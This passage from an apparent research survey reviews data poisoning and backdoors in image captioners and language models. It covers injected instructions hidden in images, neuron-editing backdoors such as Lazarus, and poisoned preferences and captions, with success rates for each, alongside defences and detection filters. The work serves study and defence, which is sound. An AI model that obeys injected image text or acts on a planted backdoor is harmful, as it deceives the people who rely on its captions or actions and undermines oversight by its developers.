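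The two findings probably differ because of how much the clean data contradicts the poison. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean data, so adding more clean text does not contradict it. The word "cat" appears often in clean captions, and a larger crawl brings in more correctly labelled cats. A false caption for an ordinary subject is closer to the Nightshade case, so the figure of 250 documents does not apply to it. That figure would be more relevant to an attacker who used false captions to give a meaning to a rare or invented word.

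Even for text, 250 is not a general threshold. Anthropic's summary of the study describes gibberish as a low-stakes behaviour and says it is unclear whether more complex behaviours follow the same pattern. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

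In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did run that later training. The researchers, from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic, trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poison, and then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. All the later training was clean. The attackers wanted the agent to download and run a hostile program whenever it met the trigger.

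When the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command for 92.7% of test prompts. The middle model did so for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%, so the attack worked better on larger models. Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command is a generous standard, but an agent in wide use would encounter the trigger many times. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

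Smaller doses did much worse. In single training runs with the rare trigger, a dose of 0.1% gave 20.0%, 0.01% gave 0.8%, and 0.0005% gave 1.4%. The smallest dose was 2,500 documents, ten times the famous 250, and 0.1% would be about 500,000 documents of the same length. Making a model take a harmful action even after a full course of later training evidently takes far more poison than making it produce gibberish. Poison that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than poison that imitated a conversation with the agent (92.7% against 3.2%). This may matter for captions, which are also ordinary prose, but the study included no training on images.

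### Clean data that strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data strengthens the poison, whereas in all the experiments above it either weakens the poison or has no effect. The simplest example is a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poison consisted of 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7". The researchers then tested the classifier on pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch, which those digits never had in training. It classified 9.8% of them as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, this rose to 60.5%. Test digits without the patch were almost never affected.

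The clean pictures helped because they ruled out the digits as an explanation for the label "7". In the poisoned pictures alone, the patch always appeared with a digit from 0 to 4, so either could explain the label. Extra data alone was not the cause, because adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%.

Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple regression model. The strength of the hidden behaviour when the trigger appears is

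$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

$n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones. $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones apart from the trigger. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for the model to attribute the wrong captions to the task and to the trigger, and $c$ is much larger because the trigger is a small detail. With the paper's illustrative values ($a=50$, $c=1{,}500$) and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is about 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. More clean data can never raise $L$ above $1/(1+c/n_p)$, or 0.77 here, so the attack still needs a minimum amount of poison.

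In an experiment with those quantities, a language model trained on the mixture answered in German for 72% of prompts where the user's name was Michael, compared with 0% after training on the poison alone. When the researchers removed the names from the training data, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried. The formula doesn't fully explain the results, since a large enough dose of poison sometimes worked without clean data. The experiments used only small models, and no experiment involved captions.

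This doesn't help an attacker who captions a plain statue "cat", because the poison has no trigger and clean pictures of cats contradict it. If the poison does have a trigger, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of captions by training a small model on that batch alone might see nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with good data.

### Poisoned preferences

Developers usually tune a generator on preferences after it has learned from captions. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) attacks this stage with a method called BadReward. The attacker submits two pictures for a prompt, for example one about fruit. The first is a good picture altered so that its features match those of strawberries, though a person still sees other fruit. The second is deliberately worse. An annotator prefers the first, and the reward model trained on that choice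 learns to favour strawberries.

The labels in the clean data were 44,900 choices by human annotators, and the attack depends on people like them preferring the altered picture. Many developers now use a VLM as the judge, and Duan and colleagues state that they did not test whether a VLM would make the same choice.

Poisoning 2% of the training pairs, or about 900, raised one reward model's preference for strawberries from 56% of comparisons to 100%, and its preference for bald chief executives from 49% to 95%. Generators tuned on poisoned preferences drew the attacker's chosen feature in up to 96.88% of pictures. When a reward model guides the tuning, it can only reinforce things the generator already draws sometimes, so the attack works much better for strawberries in a fruit bowl than for statues in place of cats.

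Duan and colleagues also found that later training on clean data can weaken a poison. They poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 during fine-tuning so that it drew a particular politician for the word "joker", and the effect steadily faded when they then tuned the model on clean preferences. The clean tuning used prompts about jokers, which is the best case for a defender, who would not normally know which word to repair. Still, Wu and colleagues measured their generators straight after training on the captions, and a commercial model would usually go through another training stage before release, so false captions may affect it less.

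### Successors that write captions themselves

Wu and colleagues trained only image generators. Developers also train new VLMs on captions from older ones, as with Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 and Mage-VL, but no published study appears to have tested how false captions from a deceived captioner affect a VLM trained on them.

There is evidence that wrong captions can poison VLMs when the attacker writes them directly. *TokenSwap* (2025) describes fine-tuning on captions with the subject and object swapped, such as a horse riding a man. The trigger was a small patch of noise in the picture. By default, half of the data was poisoned, which is a high proportion. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM on many pairs of triggers and captions, so that it learned a general rule for turning triggers into descriptions. The attacker could later create a trigger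 for a caption that was not in the poisoned data.

Neither experiment shows how an altered picture of a statue captioned "cat" would affect a model trained on it. A generator takes the word "cat" as input, so the false pair competes with photographs of cats. A VLM takes the picture as input, so the false pair competes with ordinary pictures of statues that have correct captions. An attacker targeting a VLM would presumably need to choose a rare subject for the pictures, whereas an attack on a generator calls for a rare word.

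The VLM might also learn to tell the altered statues from the ordinary ones. The alteration would then work as a trigger, so the VLM would call altered statues cats and describe ordinary ones correctly. The correctly captioned statues would provide the kind of contrast that strengthened the backdoors in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. The VLM seems most likely to learn this distinction from a universal perturbation, which puts the same pattern in every altered picture.

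## Instructions hidden in the material being captioned

An attacker who wants a statue captioned "cat" can write an instruction to the captioner on the picture itself. This is prompt injection, and it takes far less skill than computing a perturbation to disguise the statue, since anyone who can type over a photograph can try it.

### Why reading and obeying are hard to separate

A VLM processes the developer's prompt and the picture as one sequence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, write this as

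$$y=\theta_{dec}\big(\theta^{T}_{enc}(p)\oplus\theta^{I}_{enc}(x)\big)$$

Here $\theta^{T}_{enc}(p)$ and $\theta^{I}_{enc}(x)$ are the encoded prompt and picture. The symbol $\oplus$ joins them end to end, and the language model $\theta_{dec}$ generates the caption $y$ from the result. Markers may show where the picture begins and ends, but nothing in this design prevents the language model from following instructions that appear between them. The only safeguard is its learned tendency to follow instructions in prompts and describe pictures.

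The habit gives some protection. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier attacks that write an ordinary instruction on an image. When the user had also made a real request, these attacks succeeded at most 18% of the time on commercial VLMs. The researchers suggest that models may treat words in a picture as data because they get less practice at following instructions in images than in text.

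Some older captioners were safe from instructions written in images because they couldn't read them. Zhang and colleagues found that MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP couldn't recognise even black text on a white background. Today's captioners read text well because developers want it copied into the caption, so they lack this protection.

### Transcription, obedience and inheritance

Suppose the statue photograph carries a line of text telling the captioner to call it a cat.

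The captioner may simply transcribe the instruction, so that the caption describes a statue and quotes the words printed over it. The captioner only needs to be able to read the text. A prompt that forbids mentioning anything absent from the picture won't prevent this, because the words are in the picture. The caption is accurate, but any language model that later shortens or rewrites it will have the instruction in its input.

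If the instruction in the picture overrides the developer's prompt, the captioner writes "cat" and may not mention the text at all. The training set then gains the same false image-caption pair that a successful perturbation would have produced.

A successor model could also learn the instruction if enough of the affected captions survive filtering and their effect survives later training. Captions that quote the instruction would teach a VLM to write those words, which is different from acting on them. Captions that comply with an instruction visible in the image are more worrying, because each one is an example of obeying text in images. Training on many such pairs might well make a VLM more vulnerable to prompt injection through images.

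Researchers have repeatedly shown that models can transcribe or obey instructions hidden in images. None of the studies described here showed an instruction passing from an image through its caption into a model trained on that caption. The closest result is for text. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that injected instructions can reach a classifier's training set through a synthetic-data step.

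### Words in plain sight

The clearest evidence that models obey injected instructions in a description task comes from medicine. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked four VLMs to use a template to describe images of confirmed cancers from 18 patients, including scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to ignore the tumour.

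| Model | Lesions missed without injection | Lesions missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The last column combines results for instructions written on the image, on the image shown just before it, and in the text prompt. Someone posting pictures for a crawler controls only the images, but text on the image itself still did harm in almost all the tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a partial exception.

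The researchers also tested two defenses. They prompted each model to behave ethically, and they had a second copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the first copy's answer. Only the ethical prompt on Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly helped, cutting the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second copy's failure suggests that using one VLM to check another's captions may not stop these attacks, since the checker reads the same picture and the same instruction.

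In a typographic attack, words in a picture mislead a model by asserting something false about the picture, without giving the model an instruction. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested deceptive text overlaid on 100 surgical video clips covering eight tasks. When the text stayed on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 70% to 16% for Qwen2.5-VL, a series that several dataset builders use for captions. In ten clips with no bleeding, an overlay reporting bleeding cut Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%.

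They also asked the models to assess colour, flow, source and quantity before deciding whether there was bleeding. The models made errors in those intermediate answers too, though their answers about colour stayed fairly accurate. False text might therefore make a long caption wrong but internally consistent, so no contradiction would alert a reader.

Newer models resist blunt commands better, and *Repeat-After-Me* describes a way around this. The attacker puts the desired output in the image, along with a request to begin the answer with it, so the model can comply without abandoning the user's task. With a single attempt, this raised the average success rate for harmful tool calls from 8.7% to 31.7%. After an attacking language model refined the wording over repeated queries, the rate was at least 47% on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and over 82% on three open models, including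 Qwen3-VL-32B.

Those tests involved agents, and a captioner is probably an easier target. An attack on an agent fails if one character of the tool call is wrong, whereas a poisoner may need only one word in the caption. The agents also had a specific, unrelated question to answer, while a captioner gets a generic request for a description, which competes less with the injected instruction. But a caption that opens with the attacker's sentence and then describes the statue correctly would do little to redefine "cat". It would work much better for planting a brand name or a web address.

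### Words that people miss

An injected instruction can also be too small or faint for a casual viewer to notice. Clusmann and colleagues found tiny and low-contrast text about as harmful as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Low contrast weakened the attack on Anthropic's models, presumably because they often couldn't read the words. The share of missed lesions fell from 69% to 14% on Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

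Other text is unreadable until software shrinks the picture. Downscaling replaces a block of pixels with one new pixel, and common methods give some pixels in the block much more weight than others. An attacker can alter the heavily weighted pixels so that words appear in the small version that nobody would see in the large one. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) reports that such images worked on Google's Gemini and Vertex AI services, Google Assistant and the Genspark agent. The company first had to work out which resizing method each system used, and it gives no success rates. *Chameleon* (2025) automates the process by adjusting the image in response to the model's answers. It succeeded 84.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for images that didn't adapt.

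Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, measured how much an image must be shrunk to produce the effect. They generated 300 pictures of busy textures, such as foliage and woven cloth, with letter shapes worked into them. They asked four commercial VLMs to describe each picture and any text in it. They counted an attack as a success only if the model missed the instruction at 512 by 512 pixels and recovered it from a smaller copy.

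The average success rate was 58.75% at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. A pipeline that shrank its pictures to 64 pixels would get poor captions for everything, so these images are a minor risk to most dataset builders. The low rates at ordinary sizes may not apply to images like those from Trail of Bits, which exploit a particular system's resizing method.

The same study shows that a model can transcribe hidden instructions without obeying them. When the researchers put their pictures into web pages visited by an agent, the agent perceived more of the instructions but acted on them only about 4% of the time.

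Their proposed defence, ScaleGuard, checks whether a picture means the same thing at several sizes. It reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the attacker had one round to adapt. It rejected none of the matched clean pictures. Trail of Bits recommends avoiding downscaling, or at least showing users the version the model receives. A dataset builder could similarly have reviewers inspect the resized copy instead of the original.

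### Perturbations that set the tone

An adversarial perturbation can work as an instruction without containing any words. The attack by Zhang and colleagues on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP leaves the subject of the picture alone and changes how the model talks about it. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\theta(p_i,\ x+\delta),\ y_i^{(z)}\big)\quad\text{subject to } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon$$

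Here $p_i$ is a question about the picture $x$, and $y_i^{(z)}$ is an answer with the slant $z$ that the attacker wants. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model $\theta$ is likely to give that answer. ChatGPT wrote 100 questions and slanted answers for each of 15 pictures. The researchers computed each perturbation from 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest, so a success meant the slant had carried over to new questions.

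The results varied widely. On MiniGPT-4, separate hidden instructions produced a Republican slant in 45% of answers, a Democratic slant in 38%, and promotion of a cryptocurrency scheme in 51%. All three rates were higher than when the researchers typed the same request into the prompt. LLaVA answered in Spanish 21% of the time, compared with 1% when told to in the prompt. When the hidden instruction was to be negative, only 5% of LLaVA's answers were negative, compared with 3% for clean pictures.

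The text would appeal to a poisoner because it stays on the subject. ChatGPT rated about 96% of the answers as relevant to the question and the picture. A filter that measures how well a caption fits its image would be unlikely to reject such text, but it might reject the caption "cat" on a picture of a statue if it used a different encoder from the attacker's.

The attack is fragile, however. The researchers allowed each colour value to change by up to 32/255, double the usual limit in the feature-matching experiments. At 16/255, the rate of positive answers on MiniGPT-4 fell from 44% to 26%, not far above the 18% for clean pictures. Perturbations computed on MiniGPT-4 made GPT-4o no more positive and hardly more negative. JPEG compression, which many web images undergo, reduced the positive rate to 23%. When the perturbation was confined to a patch, the rate was still 52% after compression,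 but the patch was plainly visible. The researchers did not train a model on the slanted answers, and the three open models date from 2023.

### Records written from injected documents

Pipelines that turn outside documents into structured records face the same problem. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) asked five language models to produce industrial paperwork such as safety summaries, inspection reports and customs classifications. They planted instructions in the source document or at the end of the prompt, and the attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials.

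Instructions in the source document worked 57.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for instructions in the prompt. A poisoner can normally reach only the document. Success rates varied more by model. They were 84% to 90% for three small open models, 55.8% for GPT-4o, and 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model (the paper gives two different version numbers). Dataset builders often choose small open models to save money, as GPIC's builders did.

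Success also depended on which of five types of instruction was used. Telling the model to disregard its task worked least often, in 47.7% of trials. Telling it that a fact was wrong and needed changing worked best on every task, succeeding 100% of the time on GPT-4o and 45% on the Claude model. Watson and colleagues suggest this is because a correction looks like a normal request. This type of instruction would suit a caption poisoner, who wants to change one fact and leave the rest of the output looking ordinary.

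The experiment used invented text documents with no images, and nobody trained a model on the outputs. The scoring program searched the outputs for telltale strings and didn't check whether the rest was correct.

### Defences built for text

Much advice on prompt injection concerns agents. Trail of Bits, for instance, recommends that a person confirm any sensitive action triggered by text in an image. This doesn't help with a captioner, which takes no actions and causes harm through the captions it writes. Other defences remove, detect or mark the injected text, or train the model to ignore it.

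*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) uses a small classifier to find and delete the parts of a text that belong to instructions aimed at an AI system. The classifier can't follow instructions, so an attacker can't disable it simply by telling it to stop. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the attack success rate fell from 34.67% to 3.48% for GPT-4o and from 16.02% to 0.84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gains were smaller on code and tables, which differ from the classifier's training data.

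The classifier only reads text, so it can't remove instructions from a picture before the captioner sees it. A dataset builder could run it over finished captions, where it should catch many transcribed instructions. It would miss captions the captioner wrote by following a hidden instruction, because a caption like "a cat on a lawn" contains no instruction itself. For the same reason, it wouldn't delete false statements of the kind that misled the surgical models.

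*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead locates injected text, so that an investigator can trace who planted it and recover the clean remainder. The method first splits a document wherever the meaning shifts between neighbouring words. A detector then checks progressively larger groups of segments to find those containing instructions, since one instruction may span several segments. The last step looks just after each instruction for material that doesn't fit its surroundings. The researchers tested the method on eight existing attacks and eight designed to evade it, all in text. Applied to captions, it would have the same limitation as CommandSans, because a caption written by a model that obeyed a hidden instruction contains no inserted passage to find.

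Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, marks untrusted text inside the model. The software running the model usually knows which words came from outside, and small trained components alter the model's internal state at those positions to mean "do not execute". An attacker can't forge or erase the mark by writing text. On AlpacaFarm, a set of standard injection attacks, the method cut the attack success rate from 99.0% to 0.5%. An attacker with the model's weights still succeeded on 72% of 50 test items, and on 14% after further training against such attacks.

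This approach suits captioning unusually well because the marked text stays readable. In Penman's test, the model copied all 500 marked passages exactly, and a captioner should likewise copy the text of a shop sign without following any instructions in it. The software also tracks which positions in the sequence hold the picture, so it could in principle mark them, but Penman's injection tests covered only text.

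Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, train the model itself to ignore instructions in a separate channel for untrusted input. They insert a random instruction into ordinary data and generate two answers, one to the real request and one to the inserted one. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w)-r(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad r(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)$$

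where $x$ is the injected input, $y_w$ answers the real request and $y_l$ answers the inserted one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and $\pi_{ref}$ is the same probability for the original model, so $r(y)$ measures how much likelier the answer $y$ has become during training. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the model comes to favour $y_w$ over $y_l$ more than it originally did.

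For Llama-3.3-70B, this cut the attack success rate on AlpacaFarm from 95.7% to 0.5%. When asked to rephrase an imperative sentence without carrying it out, the trained model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8% before training. However, an attacker who used the weights to search for an effective suffix still succeeded 47.1% of the time.

Training on text has not stopped attacks through images. *Meta-SecAlign* reports that the image attack from *Repeat-After-Me*, by an overlapping team, still succeeds against a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained in this way, although the training cut the attack success rate on AlpacaFarm, which uses text, from 100% to 0%. A captioner's developers would presumably have to repeat the training with instructions drawn into pictures, rewarding captions that quote the instructions but describe everything else as if the instructions weren't there.

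## Captioners that carry a backdoor before they are used

An attacker who wants statues captioned "cat" can also tamper with the captioner. The pictures can then be ordinary photographs, without perturbations or hidden text, so nothing in them would alert a dataset builder. The attacker can poison the data a developer uses to fine-tune the captioner, edit its weights directly, or upload a tampered copy to a public model hub such as Hugging Face.

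### Ways into the captioner

Poisoning the fine-tuning data takes the least access. In *Object-Oriented Backdoor Attack Against Image Captioning*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who can change the training set but can't interfere with the training itself. They poisoned 30% of the examples. The attacker in Lin and colleagues' work on programmable backdoors has even less power and contributes only a small number of image-caption pairs.

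Poisoning a small share of a captioner's training examples isn't always enough to plant a backdoor. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of the examples to make captioners add a fixed phrase whenever a particular object appeared in the picture. When they trained LLaVA normally on this data, the phrase appeared in none of the captions where they wanted it. It appeared in 33% when they multiplied the loss on the poisoned examples by 10, in 67% at 100, and in all of them at 1,000. Only someone who runs the training can set this multiplier, so the paper's high success rates at 1% apply to an attacker who trains the captioner and then passes it on.

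Editing the weights directly requires hardly any training. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, describe a method from Microsoft called Lazarus, which changes a few units in a language model's last feed-forward layer. That layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(h)=\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n(h)\,w_n^{d},\qquad a_n(h)=\text{silu}\big(\langle w_n^{g},h\rangle\big)\,\langle w_n^{u},h\rangle$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state, and $a_n(h)$ is how strongly neuron $n$ responds to it. The neuron then adds the vector $w_n^{d}$ to the state from which the model picks its next token (a word or part of a word). The silu function is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, so the weights $w_n^{g}$ act as a gate. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that removing them barely changes the model's predictions. The attacker rewrites a dormant neuron's gate to open only when the trigger is present,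 and rewrites $w_n^{d}$ to push the model towards one chosen token. An output of several tokens takes about one neuron per token.

Editing seven of more than 12,000 neurons, using 23 examples, made an 8-billion-parameter model that operates a computer terminal produce the attacker's command in 98.8% of triggered tests. Editing six neurons in Qwen3.6-27B with a similar number of examples had a success rate of 51.0%, which rose to 83.7% with about 2,400 examples. The command never appeared in the tests without the trigger.

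Zeng and colleagues tested text agents, with triggers such as a date, whereas a captioner's trigger would have to be in the picture. *Under the Skin* (2026) gives some reason to think the edit could also work in a captioner. It argues that the language model inside a multimodal model processes features from pictures and text as if they came from one source, so a picture could set off a backdoor planted through text. Producing the word "cat" would need only a neuron or two, but they would have to fire at the point in the caption where the model names the subject.

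A tampered checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can carry either kind of backdoor to people who never met the attacker. *Trained to betray*, published in November 2026 by Microsoft's security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run hostile code. Its subject is coding agents, but dataset builders download captioners in much the same way. Zeng and colleagues point out that people often run a copy that a third party has compressed, fine-tuned or merged. Someone with 100 million images to caption has an obvious reason to choose a compressed copy. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited a text model to state one falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

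Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that official releases are safer, but that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could expose them too. She also reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus.

### What a triggered captioner writes

Published backdoors make a captioner write a fixed sentence, leave out or swap one object, or produce a fluent description that serves the attacker. *Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) presents a backdoor of the third kind, which turns captions into advertising slogans about the scene.

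The table gives results on two collections of captioned photographs, first Flickr8k and then the larger Flickr30k. BLEU-4 measures how many short runs of words a caption shares with human-written captions for the same picture, and higher scores are better.

| Output | Trigger | Poisoned share of training data | Attack success rate | BLEU-4 on clean images, before and after the attack | Tested by |
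|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence in place of the caption | Noise over the objects in the picture | 30% | 94.6%, 97.6% | 59.1 to 56.7, 64.4 to 63.2 | Li and colleagues |
| Fixed phrase added to the caption | A dog | 1% | 100%, 95.8% | 33.2 to 31.6, 34.6 to 32.1 | Shen and colleagues |
| Caption without the word "cat" | A cat | None | 34.1%, 70.5% | 33.2 to 31.4, 34.7 to 34.6 | Shen and colleagues |
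| Advertising slogan | Faint noise over the whole picture | 50% | 100%, 100% | 26.6 and 17.4 after the attack | Tran and Nguyen |

The quality scores are comparable only within a row, because the captioners differ. Li and colleagues used a 2015 design, Shen and colleagues used LLaVA, and Tran and Nguyen used BLIP. In the rows that include a score from before the attack, the score fell by at most 2.5 points. On COCO, a larger collection, each of Shen and colleagues' two attacks lowered LLaVA's score by about five points, which a developer who knew the original model's score might notice.

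### Phrases that repeat

The sentence in the 2024 attack was "you are under attack". The backdoored captioner also wrote it for 4.9% of the clean pictures in Flickr8k and 2.4% of those in Flickr30k. At those rates, a crawl of a million photographs would have 24,000 to 49,000 identical captions unrelated to their pictures, which any script that counts repeated captions would find.

Later attacks keep most of the caption. A 2026 thesis, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes TrojVLM, which inserts a fixed text into a caption that otherwise still describes the picture. Tran and Nguyen found that a filter adapted from work on text models removes nearly all such insertions. For each word in a caption, the filter computes

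$$F_i=\text{PPL}(s)-\text{PPL}(s_{\setminus i})$$

where PPL is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model rates a sentence, $s$ is the caption, and $s_{\setminus i}$ is the caption without word $i$. A word that doesn't belong makes the sentence less probable, so its score is high. The filter removes high-scoring words repeatedly until the remaining scores look like those of a normal sentence. TrojVLM's success rate fell from 98.2% to 1.8%, and that of a related attack, VLOOD, from 93.2% to 2.9%.

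Both attacks used conspicuous phrases, and a brand name that suited the sentence might get past the filter more often. But a dataset builder has thousands of captions to compare, and the same words after every mention of a dog would still stand out. Shen and colleagues also tried inserting a made-up web address, which is very easy to search for. It appeared in 50% to 100% of triggered captions, depending on which of five objects was the trigger.

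### Nouns that change

Shen and colleagues' second attack makes a captioner stop recognising cats, although no cat appears in the data used to plant the backdoor. They temporarily attach an extra layer that breaks the captioner's predictions into 100 named concepts. They then find the 20 concepts that contribute most to the word "cat", and train the captioner to behave as if those were absent:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{MSE}(\mathcal{A},\hat{\mathcal{A}})+\lambda_{reg}\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}+\lambda_{sup}\,\mathcal{L}_{LM}$$

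The list $\mathcal{A}$ holds the strength of each concept as the captioner writes, and $\hat{\mathcal{A}}$ is the same list with the 20 chosen concepts set to zero. The first term pulls the real strengths towards the altered ones. $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ keeps the extra layer's predictions close to those of the captioner's normal output layer, so that the change carries over to the normal layer. $\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ keeps the text close to the correct captions, and the two $\lambda$ values weight the terms. The attacker then removes the extra layer, so the finished captioner has the same structure as the original.

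The attack worked better with more training data. A captioner trained on COCO left the word "cat" out of 98.9% of the captions that should have included it. This measure overstates how useful the attack is to a poisoner, because a caption that said "kitten" would count as a success. Shen and colleagues report that most of the errors were real substitutions, such as "dog", but the attacker doesn't choose the substitute. If the substitute were usually "dog", an image generator trained on the captions would learn to draw some cats when asked for dogs, and would have few pictures from which to learn "cat".

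A filter that looks for odd wording would not catch "A dog eating a banana" because the wording is normal. But if 98.9% of the cats disappeared from the captions, a builder who ran a second captioner on a sample and compared word counts would see that the word "cat" was almost missing from the dataset. An attacker could make the change harder to detect by accepting a lower success rate.

### Descriptions that serve the attacker

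Tran and Nguyen make the captioner answer a hidden question instead of the one in the prompt. They first train a teacher model to answer the hidden question about pictures with faint noise added. A student model, which the attacker distributes as the captioner, then learns to give the teacher's answers to the same noisy pictures when the prompt asks only for a description. They report an "attack success rate" of 20.4 for captioning on Flickr8k, but this score measures how closely the text resembles a reference answer. The 100% in the table comes from a separate check of whether each output did what the attacker wanted.

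Four older methods also scored 100% on that check when the researchers adapted them to the same task, so producing the slogans was easy. The more important result is that the perplexity filter didn't remove any words. A second test blends the picture with others and measures how much the output varies, since a fixed phrase stays the same while a real description changes. This test detected the backdoor when the hidden question produced a short answer like "A house" instead of a caption, but not when the answer had the usual form for the task.

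A reader would notice slogans in a set of captions, but the hidden question could just as well ask for a flattering description of whatever food is on the plate. Shadowcast, a 2024 attack, already aimed at results like this, such as getting a VLM to describe junk food as healthy. It needed as few as 50 poisoned samples.

Lin and colleagues built a programmable backdoor, which lets the attacker choose the false caption after the captioner is in use. They pasted a small picture into the top-left corner of each poisoned training photograph and replaced the caption with a description of that picture. The captioner learned to describe whatever was in the corner and ignore the rest. A visible inset would give the attack away, so they then computed faint noise, or a meaningless-looking patch, with nearly the same features as an inset, using only a public image encoder. The attacker could get one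 statue captioned as a tabby on a sofa and the next as a kitten in a basket, with no repeated phrase or missing word.

### Rare triggers and common ones

Many backdoors respond only to a mark the attacker has added to the picture. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests defences against six attacks, with triggers that include a 30-by-30-pixel square of noise, a slight warping of the image, and an invisible text string encoded differently in each picture. *FreqDoor* (2026) hides the trigger in the image's frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness and colour vary across it. Success rates in this literature need some caution, because *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models* used more poisoned data when an attack was too weak with the standard amount, to make it a harder test for the paper's defence.

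With such a trigger, the attacker has to compromise the captioner and also get marked pictures into the crawl. An adversarial perturbation can often achieve the same result without access to the captioner's weights. A backdoor may still be worth the extra work, because one simple mark works on every picture and the attacker doesn't have to compute a new one each time.

An attacker who uses a common object as the trigger doesn't need to plant pictures. The Nightshade researchers found the word "dog" in about 0.1% of captions, so a crawl of 100 million images would contain roughly 100,000 pictures of dogs. Fewer captions than that would be poisoned, because Shen and colleagues designed their backdoor to fire only when the object is prominent. Faint noise might also set off a backdoor without the attacker's help. Tran and Nguyen chose noise as their trigger partly because poor lighting and warm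 camera sensors produce it naturally.

Cleaning a picture doesn't remove the objects in it, so a backdoor triggered by an object can survive. When Shen and colleagues passed their test images through an autoencoder, a network that redraws a picture from a compressed version, attacks that rely on added marks mostly stopped working, while their object-triggered attacks still worked. Their backdoors also worked on photographs from other collections. Captioners trained on Flickr8k added the phrase to their captions for between 45% and 100% of COCO pictures containing the trigger object, depending on the object. These percentages are rough, since few test pictures show any one object prominently enough to count.

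A common trigger has a drawback for the attacker, because it also activates the backdoor while the developer is testing the captioner. If the trigger is a dog and dogs appear in 0.1% of pictures, someone who read 1,000 captions of random pictures would see about one for a picture of a dog. If that caption ended in "bad model with backdoor injection", the phrase that Shen and colleagues used, it would be enough to reveal the backdoor, but if it called the dog a fox, the reader would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake.

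## Whether poison survives from one model generation to the next

A captioner that labels statues as cats can corrupt the model trained on its captions. That second model may later produce captions, answers or pictures for training a third, as older VLMs already do for newer ones. The poison reaches the third model only if it appears in what the second produces in normal use. Nearly all the research on this concerns language models, and most of it finds that ordinary poison does not reach the third model.

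### Topics that hardly anyone asks about

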